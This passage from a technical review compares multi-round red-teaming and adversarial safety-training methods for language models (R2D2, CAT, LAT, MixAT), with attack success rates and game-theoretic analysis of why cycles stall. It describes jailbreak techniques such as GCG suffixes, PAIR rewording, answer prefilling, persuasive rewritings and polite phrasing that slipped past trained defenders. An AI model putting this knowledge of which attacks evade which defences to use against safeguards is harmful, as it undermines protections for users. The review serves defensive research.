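| Paulus and colleagues, 2024 | 1 | Yes, before and after further attacker training | None in the robustness experiment |
| Ge and colleagues | 4 | Used in training | Hand-written prompts and public benchmarks |
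| Guo and colleagues | 3 | Tested on six models | Separate safety benchmarks |
| Wang and colleagues | 2 | Yes, on new goals | Six attacks known to the attacker and five left out |
| *Adversarial Preference Learning* | 30 | Used in training | Four types of attack from a public benchmark |

Ge and colleagues began with a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model that had received little safety training. After four rounds, its rate of unsafe answers had fallen by up to 84.7% when scored by a reward model and by 53.7% when scored by human judges. The human figure is safer to rely on, since reward models also selected the answers that the defender trained on. The 700 hand-written test prompts came from the same collection as the 1,700 training seeds, so they mostly test new examples of familiar attacks. The starting model is also a weak comparison, because a single pass over the same amount of data might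 have achieved much of the improvement.

Guo and colleagues sampled 600 attack goals and 1,000 harmless prompts in each of three rounds, with conversations of up to five turns. They report that the defender improved on single-turn and multi-turn safety benchmarks without refusing harmless requests more often. Those benchmarks are separate from the training attacks, but their prompts do not adapt to the defender.

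In the same study, the attacker's mean success rate across six models rose from 58.1% after one round to 63.9% after three. Most of the gain came from the weaker models, such as Vicuna-7B, where the rate rose from 51% to 64%. Against GPT-4o it rose from 65% to 66.5%, and against Claude 3.5 from 54.5% to 56%, a gain of three prompts out of 200 in each case. In the later rounds, the attacker may have learned more about models like its training partner than about stronger ones.

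Wang and colleagues' two rounds show most clearly how much the choice of test matters. The researchers call their attacker's prompts "unseen" attacks because the 100 test goals were new, but the defender had trained against the same attacker. The attacker had eight attempts at each goal.

| Attack | Original defender | After round one | After round two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own attacker, before adapting to this defender | 55% | 4% | 7% |
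| Own attacker, after adapting to this defender | 73% | 9% | Not tested |
| Code-based attack, known to the attacker | 68.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Few-shot attack, left out | 3.75% | 1.25% | 1.25% |
| Simple adaptive attack, left out | 100% | 96% | 38% |

After one round, the simple adaptive attack still succeeded 96% of the time, even though the work looked nearly finished when measured with the cycle's own attacker. The second round cut the adaptive attack's success rate by 58 percentage points but barely changed the result for the cycle's own attacker. The other three attacks left out of the attacker's preparation had never succeeded against the original model, so they could not show any improvement.

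That 58-point drop is the best sign in this study that a second round can help against an unfamiliar attack, but it concerns only one attack, and the 100% starting rate comes from a rule-based judge. According to a language-model judge, the original defender already resisted most of these attacks, so refusal training may have changed the form of the responses more than their harmfulness.

*Adversarial Preference Learning* offers a better control. Its attacker wrote eight versions of each prompt, and the method chose the one with the highest score:

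$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{def}}(\text{bad answer}\mid x')}{\pi_{\text{def}}(\text{good answer}\mid x')}-\alpha\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{bad answer}\mid x')}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{good answer}\mid x')}.$$

The first term is high when the attack $x'$ makes the current defender favour the bad answer. The second subtracts a share, $\alpha$, of the same effect on the original model, which favours attacks on weaknesses that are particular to the current one. The researchers compared the full method with a version whose attacker stayed frozen, and with ordinary preference training on the original prompts. None of the four attack types in the test came from the cycle's own attacker. For Mistral-7B the results were:

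| Test | Original model | Ordinary preference training | Frozen attacker | Attacker trained each round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests (ASR) | 56.25% | 32.50% | 31.25% | 11.25% |
| Rewritten requests (ASR) | 46.25% | 33.00% | 30.50% | 16.00% |
| Rewritten requests, with examples (ASR) | 43.75% | 33.75% | 37.50% | 23.75% |
| Gradient-based search (ASR) | 67.50% | 58.75% | 55.00% | 41.25% |
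| Over-refusal | 20.00% | 29.33% | 31.56% | 40.89% |

With a frozen attacker, the defender was about as robust as after ordinary preference training. Training the attacker between rounds brought a further reduction of about 14 to 20 points on every attack. This is direct evidence that renewing the attacks can help against other kinds of attack. But over-refusal doubled from its original level, so part of the gain may come from the defender refusing more often in general.

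The benefit was much smaller for Llama 3 8B Instruct, which already had Meta's safety training. Training the attacker instead of keeping it frozen left two of the four attack success rates unchanged and lowered another by less than two percentage points. The only clear improvement was on the rewritten requests with examples, where the rate fell from 13.75% to 6.25%.

Each of these thirty rounds was also very short, with eight updates to the defender. This refresh interval of $N=8$ is within the range of joint training. One round in the study by Guo and colleagues would contain about 600 updates if every sampled prompt yielded one training example and the stated batch size of eight was the total. The Mistral experiment therefore supports renewing the attacks frequently. It does not show that a few long rounds would beat one pass with the same amount of data and training, and none of the other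 language-model studies in the table included that control.

### How many rounds, and when to stop

More rounds give the attacker more chances to find new weaknesses, but each one takes computation and may make the defender more reluctant to answer. Many studies fix the number of rounds. Wang and colleagues chose two for convenience, but within each round the attacker worked until it had succeeded on 95% of its goals or completed five passes. Ge and colleagues describe repeating the cycle until the defender can withstand the attacker. By their final round, the defender's safety was no longer changing much.

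A stopping rule based on the cycle's own attacker can end training too early. That attacker may stop finding new attacks while the defender still has serious weaknesses, as the 96% success rate of the simple adaptive attack showed. Testing with a new attacker helps to show whether the defender is robust or the original attacker is just too limited. If the new attacker succeeds often, another round is worthwhile.

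Small test sets create a separate problem. If no attack succeeds on $n$ independent goals, a 95% upper limit on the true success rate follows from

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad p\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

If no attack succeeds on 100 goals, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, and it takes about 300 goals to bring that upper limit down to 1%. In the second round of the study by Wang and colleagues, the difference between 9% and 7% was two goals out of 100, which is too small to show that the defender had improved.

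The same caution applies to stopping when a curve levels off. In *Adversarial Preference Learning*, GPT-4o compared the defender's answers with the original model's. The defender's win rate peaked at 83.3% around round 25 with a trained attacker, and at 80% around round 15 with a frozen one. The researchers take this as a sign that a trained attacker keeps the defender improving for longer. But the test had only 60 prompts, so the two peaks differ by only two prompts. As the researchers raised $\alpha$ in steps from 0 to 1, the win rate went from 75% to 72%, 83%, 72%, 73% and 65%. This irregular pattern suggests that much of the variation is noise.

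A more reliable rule would set the number of attempts per goal before the first round, reserve an attack family for testing, and limit over-refusal. Training could then stop when two successive rounds bring no improvement larger than the expected noise, or when over-refusal reaches the limit. Developers who check the reserved family after every round are using it to make decisions, so they need another family for the final evaluation.

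### What changes between rounds, and what stays fixed within them

Repeated cycles improve on a single pass mainly because each round starts from the weaknesses that remain. In the first round run by Wang and colleagues, fictional scenarios and role-play were the most common kind of successful strategy, at about 25%. After the defender trained on the successful attacks, their share fell below 5%, and neutral technical language and indirect questions became the most common. A fixed dataset would have kept supplying role-play prompts that the defender could already handle. New attacks also restore the training signal, which fades when the defender stops failing on a stored set of prompts.

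However, the attacker faces a frozen model within each round. Wang and colleagues point out that an attacker that reliably defeats a frozen model has little incentive to explore, and this applies to the later part of any long attack phase. Diversity rewards and new goals can reduce the problem, but the defender cannot respond until the phase ends.

During fine-tuning, the attacks used to train the defender may stop working long before the round ends. In the AdvPrompter experiment, one pass over 2,000 prompts reduced the original attacker's single-attempt success rate to zero.

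Shorter rounds waste less training on obsolete attacks, but the attacker must adapt more often. AdvPrompter takes 16 hours to train an attacker, so ten rounds would take nearly a week for the attacker training alone, though continuing from the previous attacker might be quicker. Paulus and colleagues argue that alternating between training the two models is inefficient and potentially unstable. They cite a textbook on numerical optimisation, which gives a general reason for concern but doesn't measure how often language-model training has these problems.

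## Why repeated cycles can stall or undo earlier gains

Red-teaming can continue for many rounds without making progress if the defender loses an old defence each time it learns a new one. Game theory offers a simple way to describe this failure, and helps show whether it comes from the two sides taking turns or from the defender forgetting.

### The cycle as a game

Repeated red-teaming cycles are roughly a series of alternating best responses, in which each side adopts the strategy that does best against its opponent's current one. A long attack phase approximates a best response because the attacker searches for whatever works best against a frozen defender. The fine-tuning phase also approximates one, because the defender trains until it resists the attacks it has just been shown. If the series reaches a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing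 alone, it can stay there, but it is not guaranteed to reach one.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are three styles of attack, A, B and C. Each succeeds 60% of the time against a defender that has no patch for it and 5% of the time against a defender that has one. In each round, the attacker picks a style that still works and the developers patch it.

| Round | Style patched | ASR on A, B and C if each patch erases the last | ASR on A, B and C if patches accumulate |
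|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 5%, 60%, 60% | 5%, 60%, 60% |
| 2 | B | 60%, 5%, 60% | 5%, 5%, 60% |
| 3 | C | 60%, 60%, 5% | 5%, 5%, 5% |

If attackers use three styles and each patch against one style erases the previous patch, every round can still appear to work. The developers retest the defender only on the attacks they have just patched and measure a 5% attack success rate. The next attacker then switches to another style and succeeds 60% of the time. Testing all three styles would show an average success rate of 41.7% after every round, with no improvement from one round to the next.

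They could improve matters a little by keeping all three defenders and sending each request to one of them at random. Each style would then meet its own patch one time in three, for a success rate of

$$\frac{5\%+60\%+60\%}{3}\approx 41.7\%.$$

This is the equilibrium if a defender can hold only one patch at a time. The attacker gains nothing by switching styles, and any other mix of patches leaves some style with a higher success rate. It is still a weak defence, because an attacker with three attempts, each against a newly drawn defender, would succeed about 80% of the time.

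If patches accumulate, three rounds bring all three styles down to 5%. The players take turns in the same way in both cases, so the failure comes from the defender's forgetting rather than from turn-taking alone.

Real models probably forget only partly. Suppose that each later round removes a fraction $f$ of the protection that remains from an earlier patch. A patch that is $k$ rounds old then leaves a success rate of

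$$60\%-55\%\times(1-f)^k.$$

With $f=0.2$, the attack success rate is 5% for the most recently patched style, 16% for the one patched before it and about 25% for the oldest. The attacker returns to the oldest patch, the developers repair it, and another patch becomes the oldest, so further rounds never bring the highest success rate below about 25%. With ten styles in rotation, the oldest patch is nine rounds old and the highest rate is about 53%. Mild forgetting can therefore cancel most of the benefit of a cycle when attackers have many styles to choose from.

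### A classifier that never settles

Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022) prove in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* that alternating best responses can fail in this way. Their classifier is simple enough to analyse exactly. It multiplies each of an example's features by a learned weight, adds the results, and uses the sign of the sum as the label $y$, either $+1$ or $-1$. The average value of feature $i$ is $\mu_i$ in one class and $-\mu_i$ in the other. The attacker may shift every feature by up to $\varepsilon$. If $|\mu_i|\le\varepsilon$, the feature is non-robust, because the attacker can move its average to zero or past it.

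Take a feature with $\mu=0.01$ and an attacker with $\varepsilon=0.02$, the values in one of their experiments. For the class $y=+1$, the game goes as follows:

1. On unmodified data the feature averages 0.01, so the model gives it a positive weight.
2. The best attack on a positive weight subtracts 0.02. The average becomes −0.01, and a model trained on the attacked data gives the feature a negative weight.
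3. The best attack on a negative weight adds 0.02. The average becomes 0.03, and the next model gives the feature a positive weight again.

The attacker then goes back to subtracting. Each model suits the attack it was trained on but not the next one. Balcan and colleagues prove that if the data contain enough non-robust features and the training penalises large weights strongly enough, the weights never converge.

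A robust equilibrium still exists. Every equilibrium has the same classifier, which gives zero weight to all non-robust features. In the equilibrium that Balcan and colleagues construct, the attacker shifts each non-robust feature by exactly its own average. The feature then averages zero in both classes, so using it doesn't help the model. If the attacker instead shifts the feature as far as it can, the feature becomes informative again in the opposite direction, and the next model uses it.

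The harmless jailbreak-style prompts in WildJailbreak make that style a less informative sign of harm, which is loosely similar to how the equilibrium attack makes a non-robust feature less informative.

Balcan and colleagues also tried training that avoids the cycle. For a linear classifier, a formula gives the worst attack on any set of weights, so the defender can minimise its loss while accounting for how the attack changes as the weights change. They compared this with alternating training on artificial data with one robust feature, which was correct 70% of the time, and many non-robust ones. The alternating model classified every unmodified example correctly, but an attacker could change its answer on all of them. The model trained with the formula was right on 70% of examples and stayed right on them under attack. On images of handwritten zeros and ones, accuracy under attack after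 ten rounds was about 20% with alternating training and 80% with the formula.

The proof shows that alternation can fail, but not how often it fails in practice. It assumes that both players find an exact best response each time, which fine-tuning only approximates. It also assumes that the defender fits each new model only to the latest attack, and so completely forgets earlier ones. Balcan and colleagues note that alternating best responses do reach an equilibrium in several other classes of game.

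### Whether taking turns is unstable in itself

Updating both players at once does not necessarily remove the instability that Paulus and colleagues associate with alternation, as a simple game shows. One player chooses a number $x$ to try to make the product $xy$ small, while the other chooses $y$ to try to make it large. The equilibrium is $x=y=0$.

Suppose both players take small gradient steps of size $\eta$ at the same time:

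$$x_{t+1}=x_t-\eta y_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t+\eta x_t.$$

Squaring and adding gives

$$x_{t+1}^2+y_{t+1}^2=(1+\eta^2)(x_t^2+y_t^2),$$

so the distance from the equilibrium grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$ at every step. With $\eta=0.1$ that is only about 0.5% per step, but after 1,000 steps the players are about 145 times as far away as when they started.

Now let them take turns, so that the second player responds to the first player's new position:

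$$x_{t+1}=x_t-\eta y_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t+\eta x_{t+1}.$$

In this version, the quantity $x^2+y^2-\eta xy$ stays constant. For any step size below 2, the players therefore stay on a fixed ellipse around the equilibrium, neither reaching it nor drifting away. Simultaneous updates are less stable in this game.

Longer turns produce larger jumps. If $x$ and $y$ must lie between −1 and 1 and each player moves all the way to its best response, the point $(x, y)$ jumps from corner to corner of the square forever. This case is the closest analogue of a cycle with long rounds.

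A penalty that pulls each player towards a fixed point can make the updates converge. Suppose the penalty is $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}x^2$ for the first player and $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}y^2$ for the second. With no limits on $x$ and $y$, the best responses are $x=-y/\lambda$ and $y=x/\lambda$, so one full exchange multiplies $y$ by $-1/\lambda^2$. Full best responses therefore converge if $\lambda$ is above 1 and diverge if it is below 1. With small enough gradient steps, both simultaneous and alternating updates converge for any positive $\lambda$. A weak penalty may therefore be enough for short rounds but not for long ones.

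Safety training often includes a comparable penalty, which keeps the model close to a reference copy. In related work, *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) proves that an idealised alternating game between a driving policy and an adversary converges to a unique equilibrium. The proof shows that alternating training isn't always unstable, but it requires a regularised game and exact updates, so it doesn't guarantee that language-model training will converge.

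The idealised game that Paulus and colleagues analyse has a similar property. They treat the defender as a table with a separate entry for every prompt. The best way to answer a prompt does not depend on how often the attacker sends it, so the defender has the same best response to every attacker. If the defender moved first and the attacker second, one turn each would reach the equilibrium, and neither side would have a reason to cycle. Unlike the table, a real language model uses the same weights for all prompts, so learning to resist one attack can change how it answers another and make it forget an earlier defence.

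Experiments by Paulus and colleagues also suggest that joint training needs help to stay stable. Their attacker and defender learn from prompts and answers generated by moving averages of the two models, which change more slowly than the models themselves. In one test on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, the current models generated the training examples instead. The attack success rate (ASR) against the final defender rose from 8.5% to 49.5% on WildJailbreak's attacks, and from 4.7% to 19.9% on HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests. Both versions trained the two models together, so alternation cannot explain the difference. The researchers suggest that without the averages, a model may overfit to recent changes.

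### What a frozen defender does to the attacker

Long rounds can also reduce the variety of attacks. If one style works better than the others against a frozen defender, the attacker's best response is to use that style every time. The developers then receive many examples of one weakness and few of any others, so their patch is narrow.

Liu and colleagues measured this narrowing. They trained one attacker against a frozen defender and another by self-play, in which a single model learned to attack and defend at the same time. They then used GPT-4o to sort the attacks into 35 known tactics.

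| Measure | Attacker trained against a frozen defender | Self-play attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attacks using the most common tactic | 86.3% | No more than 30% |
| Effective number of strategies | 1.9 | 4.6 |

The effective number of strategies gives little weight to tactics the attacker rarely uses. The self-play attacks also had a much higher perplexity under the original model (24.7 compared with 8.6), meaning that the model was worse at predicting their text. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign of novelty, but clumsy or garbled prompts would also raise perplexity, so the tactic counts are stronger evidence.

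The attacker trained against a frozen defender also followed its instructions less reliably. Liu and colleagues call a rewritten prompt faithful if a classifier puts it in the same category, harmful or harmless, as its seed. The share of faithful prompts fell to about 60%. In a red-teaming cycle, developers usually pair each attack with a response suited to its seed. If the attacker has turned a harmful request into a harmless one and the developers still pair it with a refusal, they teach the defender to refuse harmless requests. Filtering out unfaithful prompts would prevent this but would discard a large part of the attacker's output.

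Wallace and colleagues saw the same pattern at OpenAI, though they published no figures for it. Attackers trained alone did well mainly against the defender they had trained against, and they were more likely to settle on a few strategies.

These comparisons probably overstate the problem for a real cycle. Liu and colleagues' attacker trained against a frozen defender, whereas the attacker in a repeated cycle faces a new defender each round. The self-play attacker also shared its weights with the defender, so the schedule wasn't the only difference between the two attackers. An attacker in a cycle with moderate rounds would probably fall between them.

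### What is known about forgetting between rounds

The three-style example depends on the defender forgetting how to resist earlier attacks, and there is little direct evidence that this happens in safety fine-tuning. One could test for it by saving the attacker from the first round, running it against the defender from every later round, and checking whether its success rate rises again. Published multi-round studies do not seem to report such a test.

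Ge et al. and Guo et al. both renew the attacker each round because new weaknesses may appear when the defender changes. This reasoning applies both to weaknesses that a round of training created and to old ones that have come back. Developers need new attacks to find the newly created weaknesses, but they could catch the returning ones with attacks they have already stored.

Wang and colleagues ran only two rounds, too few to show whether the role-play attacks patched in the first round would have returned.

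A more recent system was designed with forgetting in mind. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ReSI*, automate the whole cycle, including the choice of training method. In each round, the system attacks the current model with several red-teaming methods, tries out different ways of training on the successful attacks and keeps the best result. The training data can contain three kinds of example:

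$$\lambda_{\text{current}}+\lambda_{\text{replay}}+\lambda_{\text{general}}=1.$$

The three shares are safety examples built from the latest attacks, examples replayed from earlier safety training, and ordinary tasks such as mathematics problems. A new model replaces the old one only if it is safer, still follows instructions well enough and does not refuse too many harmless requests. The limits on losses are relative to the original model, so small losses in each round cannot add up to a large one. If no candidate passes, the cycle stops and the current model stays in place.

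On X-Teaming, a multi-turn attack not used in training, the average ASR across four models fell from 86.0% to 31.5%. Zheng and colleagues also report that the models kept or improved their existing resistance on HarmBench. These results show that a repeated cycle need not undo earlier safety training, but they don't show how much replay contributed. The system can set the replay share to zero, and always does so in its first small-scale trials. A direct test would run the same cycle with and without replay and measure both defenders against the attacks from each earlier round.

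Forgetting is easier to avoid when the defence lies outside the model's weights. *RvB* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which neither side trains a model. In one experiment, the defending agent repairs vulnerabilities in a web application. In another, it adds rules to a filter that screens prompts for jailbreaks. A software patch or a written rule stays in place until somebody removes it, so fixes can accumulate over rounds. In the software experiment, the defence success rate rose to 80% by the third round and 90% by the fifth.

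The filter was less successful. It stopped up to 45% of attacks while blocking almost no harmless prompts. Written rules may be easy to keep, but it is hard to write them broadly enough to cover every way of phrasing a request.

### Making gains last

The most direct remedy is to keep old attacks in the training data. This closely resembles fictitious play, a 1951 method from game theory in which each player responds to the average of the opponent's past play. In a two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of strategies, the average strategies approach an equilibrium even if the latest ones keep changing. For the defender, fictitious play means training on attacks from all previous rounds, with each round weighted equally.

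In the three-style example with complete forgetting, the defender would patch whichever style the attacker had used most often. Over many rounds, the attacker would use each style about equally often, as the defender would each patch, and the average attack success rate would approach 41.7%. The latest defender would still have only one patch, so a developer who released it would get none of the benefit of averaging. Training one model on all three styles can do better, because a language model may be able to hold several patches at once. If it can, the attack success rate falls to 5% on each style.

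Replay applies the same idea to only a sample of the old attacks, so it takes less compute. If 20% of the safety data comes from replay and four earlier rounds share it equally, each old round supplies 5% of the data, or 500 examples in a set of 10,000. That may be enough to maintain an existing defence, which is usually easier than teaching a new one, but the right share depends on the model and is worth testing.

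The defender may continue to resist the exact prompts in the replay set while becoming vulnerable to new ones in the same style. If developers also keep old attacker models, they can generate new examples of each style and test every defender against every earlier attacker. Those tests would immediately reveal the cycle in the three-style example.

Wallace and colleagues ran a test of this kind on the attacker in their self-play experiments. The attacker's success rate rose and fell as the defender patched one strategy and the attacker found another, a pattern that could mean either steady progress or a cycle. When the researchers tested saved versions of the attacker against saved versions of the defender, later attackers were almost always better at breaking every defender, including the early ones, so the attacker was building on what it had learned. The matching test for a defender would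 check whether later versions resist the early attackers at least as well as earlier versions did.

Fictitious play also trains the attacker against both past and current defenders. An attack that exploits a quirk of only the latest model then receives less reward, so training more strongly favors attacks on weaknesses that persist across models. OpenAI's GPT-Red trained against a varied population of defenders for a related reason.

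Using several attackers can help developers patch more attack styles in each round. In the three-style example, attackers specialising in A, B and C would let them patch all three in one round. But adding more attackers is not enough if they share a starting model and reward, because they may all settle on the same best style. To avoid this, developers can start from different models, reward attackers for differing from one another or combine unrelated methods. Zheng and colleagues take the last approach, using three red-teaming methods and adjusting how much each contributes to the training data.

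Shorter rounds limit how far the defender can move before the attacker responds. Balcan and colleagues tested this on the images of zeros and ones by varying the number of gradient steps the defender took against each set of attacks. With one step, alternating training produced a classifier about as robust as one trained with the exact formula for the worst attack. With two steps, accuracy under attack fell by about 10 percentage points, and with three it fell by almost 20. The classifier was linear and recomputing the attack took very little computation, so the exact numbers won't carry over to language models, where each new set of attacks takes much more work.

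## Recomputing the attack at every training step

The shortest possible round recomputes the attack before every update of the defender. The oldest joint-training methods for language models work roughly this way, without training an attacker model. An optimisation algorithm alters a harmful prompt, or the numbers the defender computes from it, until a harmful answer becomes likely under the current weights. The defender then trains on the altered version, much as in the original procedure for image classifiers. Three methods from 2024 differ mainly in whether the optimiser alters the text, the embeddings of its words, or the model's internal activations.

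### A pool of text attacks

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark of harmful requests and a training method called R2D2. R2D2 generates its attacks with greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), an algorithm that adds a string of tokens (words or word fragments) to a harmful request and repeatedly swaps tokens to make a chosen harmful answer more probable. GCG took about 20 minutes on one data-centre graphics processor to produce a single attack on a 7-billion-parameter model. R2D2 trains on eight attacks in each of 500 updates, so building all 4,000 from scratch would take more than 1,300 processor-hours.

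R2D2 reduces this by keeping a pool of 180 attacks and improving them as training goes on. Each update runs as follows:

1. Draw eight attacks at random from the pool.
2. Improve each one with five steps of GCG against the current defender.
3. Update the defender on the improved attacks and on ordinary conversations.
4. After every 50 updates, reset a random fifth of the pool so that the attacks stay varied.

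The loss has three parts. One penalises the harmful answer, one rewards a fixed refusal, and one preserves the model's ordinary abilities:

$$-\log\big(1-p_\theta(t\mid x')\big)-\log p_\theta(r\mid x')+L_{\text{chat}}.$$

Here $x'$ is the attack, $t$ is the harmful text that GCG targets, $r$ is the refusal and $L_{\text{chat}}$ is the usual loss on ordinary conversations. The whole run took 16 hours on eight processors, or 128 processor-hours. The saving means that attacks are only partly updated before each use, because each one comes up only about once in 22 updates and then gets five search steps to adjust to all the changes in the defender since its last use.

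On HarmBench's test requests, GCG succeeded against the resulting model 6.3% of the time, compared with 69.4% for Zephyr 7B, a model built from the same base without adversarial training. The gain was much smaller against other kinds of attack. PAIR, in which another model keeps rewording the request after each failure, still succeeded 47.8% of the time (59.1% for Zephyr), and a branching version of PAIR succeeded 61.9% of the time (67.8% for Zephyr). Even without any attack, the model complied with 50.6% of requests that came with a background document, compared with 1.3% of standard requests. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that training may need several kinds of attack to produce robustness that generalises.

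### From text to word embeddings

Searching over text is slow because one word can't be changed gradually into another. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a string of 20 tokens has about $10^{90}$ possible values, and GCG has to test candidate swaps one by one. But a model turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers, before processing it. An attack can change these numbers by tiny amounts, so it can use the gradient to find directly which small change makes the harmful answer more likely.

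Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, built a training method on this idea and called it continuous adversarial training (CAT). For each harmful prompt, the optimiser takes ten gradient steps to find a change $\delta$ to the embeddings $e$ that favours a harmful answer $\hat y$. The change to any one token may be no larger than $\varepsilon$, which they set at 5% to 10% of the average size of an embedding. The defender then learns to make the harmful answer less likely and a safe answer $y$ more likely on the altered embeddings:

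$$\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid e+\delta)-\log p_\theta(y\mid e+\delta)+L_{\text{chat}}.$$

The first term has no lower limit, because the logarithm keeps falling as the probability approaches zero. The researchers therefore added a cut-off, beyond which making the harmful answer even less likely barely lowers the loss further. They also tested R2D2's version of this term, which levels off by itself, but it gave a considerably worse balance between safety and usefulness. A second method, CAPO, uses a preference-training loss similar to DPO and needs no ordinary conversations.

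One R2D2 attack takes 2,565 forward passes and 5 backward passes through the model, while one CAT attack takes 10 of each, so R2D2 uses about 128 times as many passes per attack. Xhonneux and colleagues estimate the ratio over a whole training run at 299 or more. That figure is rougher because it assumes 2,000 updates for R2D2, while Mazeika and colleagues report 500.

This training also helped against real prompts, which had been an open question because a permitted change to the embeddings usually doesn't correspond to any text. CAT lowered the average success rate of three text-based attacks on all the models tested, though PAIR still worked often on two of them. After CAPO training, Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, resisted every attack in the main tests. When the researchers ran CAPO on another small model without the embedding attacks, the model's robustness did not improve, so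 the gain came from the attacks.

They also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the reported p-value of 0.0075 is what a correlation of that size gives with only four data points.

The same study found a failure that recomputing the attack would not fix. The harmful requests in the training data were mostly commands. The R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but agreed when the same request began with "Could you please", and polite phrasing also got it to comply with harmful requests. Xhonneux and colleagues saw the same pattern in their own models. The optimiser finds a new $\delta$ at every update, but it always starts from the same commands, so the model can still learn to associate the grammar of a command with harm.

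### Perturbing the hidden activations

Latent adversarial training (LAT) moves the attack further inside the model. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, treat the model as two parts. The first part, $f_\theta$, turns the prompt into hidden activations, and the second, $g_\theta$, turns those activations into an answer. The optimiser looks for a small change to the activations that makes the harmful answer $\tilde y$ likely, and the defender learns to give the safe answer $y$ in spite of it:

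$$\min_\theta L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,y\big),\qquad \delta=\arg\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,\tilde y\big).$$

Sheshadri and colleagues add a term that penalises the harmful answer, as R2D2 and CAT do, and perturb four layers spread through the network. Training also includes ordinary conversations or a penalty for drifting from the original model's answers to them. They work on hidden layers because these represent more abstract features than the input does. They hypothesise that training there can remove more of the mechanisms behind an unwanted behaviour, whereas ordinary fine-tuning tends to suppress the behaviour.

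The jailbreak experiments combined activation attacks with embedding attacks. This combination required nine times as many passes through the model as plain refusal training, and R2D2 required 6,558 times as many. However, R2D2 used only about 36 times as much processor time as the combination.

Later implementations don't always recompute the perturbation for every update. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses 16 search steps followed by four updates of the defender. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), which applies LAT to leaks of private information, uses eight search steps and two updates. These intervals between searches are still far shorter than any practical red-teaming cycle.

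For Llama 3 8B Instruct, Sheshadri and colleagues report these attack success rates:

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests | 8.6% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Starting the model's answer for it | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples in the prompt, plus GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0% |

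The training included none of these text attacks, so the protection carried over from activations to prompts. The model also complied with 99.8% of the harmless requests that the researchers wrote to resemble the harmful ones. The true attack success rates may be even lower, since manual checks suggested that the judge sometimes marked failed attacks as successes. However, the researchers found ways to jailbreak the model by hand.

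### The same defences under other attacks

*MixAT* (2025) reports less favourable results. It tests the three methods on the same 40 harmful requests with seven kinds of prompt, including persuasive rewritings and human-written jailbreak templates. It also reports how many requests succeeded with at least one kind of prompt, which is closer to what a determined attacker could achieve. The table shows some of the results for Zephyr 7B. The last column gives compliance with XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests that look harmful.

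| Training | GCG | Persuasive rewritings | PAIR | Human-written templates | At least one attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 87.5% | 97.5% | 100% | 100% | 98.8% |
| R2D2 | 0% | 65.0% | 7.5% | 45.0% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| CAT | 5.0% | 40.0% | 42.5% | 5.0% | 70.0% | 50.8% |
| LAT, with a penalty for drifting | 45.0% | 62.5% | 85.0% | 80.0% | 97.5% | 93.2% |
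| LAT, with ordinary conversations | 20.0% | 30.0% | 27.5% | 15.0% | 52.5% | 38.4% |
| Persuasive rewritings only | 55.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% | 57.5% | 77.5% | 94.0% |

R2D2 stopped all GCG attacks but let through 65% of persuasive rewritings. A model trained on persuasive rewritings let through 2.5% of them but 55% of GCG attacks. R2D2, CAT and LAT constantly recompute the attack during training, but this did not close the gap against other kinds of attack, because each new attack was of the same kind as the one it replaced.

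The reason is the permitted set $\mathcal{S}$ in the min-max objective, which lets CAT's optimiser move each token's embedding a short way but keeps the number and order of the tokens fixed. A persuasive rewriting has different words in a different order and is usually longer, so it lies outside the set. CAT can protect against it only by generalising, and it generalises more easily to a string of odd tokens than to a fluent argument.

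*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) proves that, for simplified transformers trained on linear regression, training with larger embedding perturbations gives a tighter bound on the error that an adversarial suffix can cause. The proof covers suffix attacks, the type that GCG produces, but not rewriting.

Individual figures in this table are uncertain because each request counts for 2.5 percentage points and results for PAIR conflict between studies. Xhonneux and colleagues found that PAIR succeeded 40% of the time against the R2D2 model and 10% against their own CAT version of Zephyr, while *MixAT* reports 7.5% and 42.5%, which reverses the ranking. Part of the difference may come from the chat template, the formatting that marks where the user's message ends and the model's answer begins. Xhonneux and colleagues found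 that R2D2 was robust only with the template and useful only without it.

### Adding text attacks to the perturbations

MixAT changes where the perturbation starts. For about half of the training batches, it first replaces the harmful request with a persuasive rewriting, drawn from 40 strategies, and then searches for a small embedding change around that rewriting. The other batches perturb the plain request as CAT does. The permitted set becomes

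$$\{x'+\delta : x'\in\mathcal{R}(x),\ \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon\},$$

where $\mathcal{R}(x)$ contains the rewritings of request $x$. The slow search over text disappears, because another language model writes the rewritings cheaply, and the fast search over embeddings remains.

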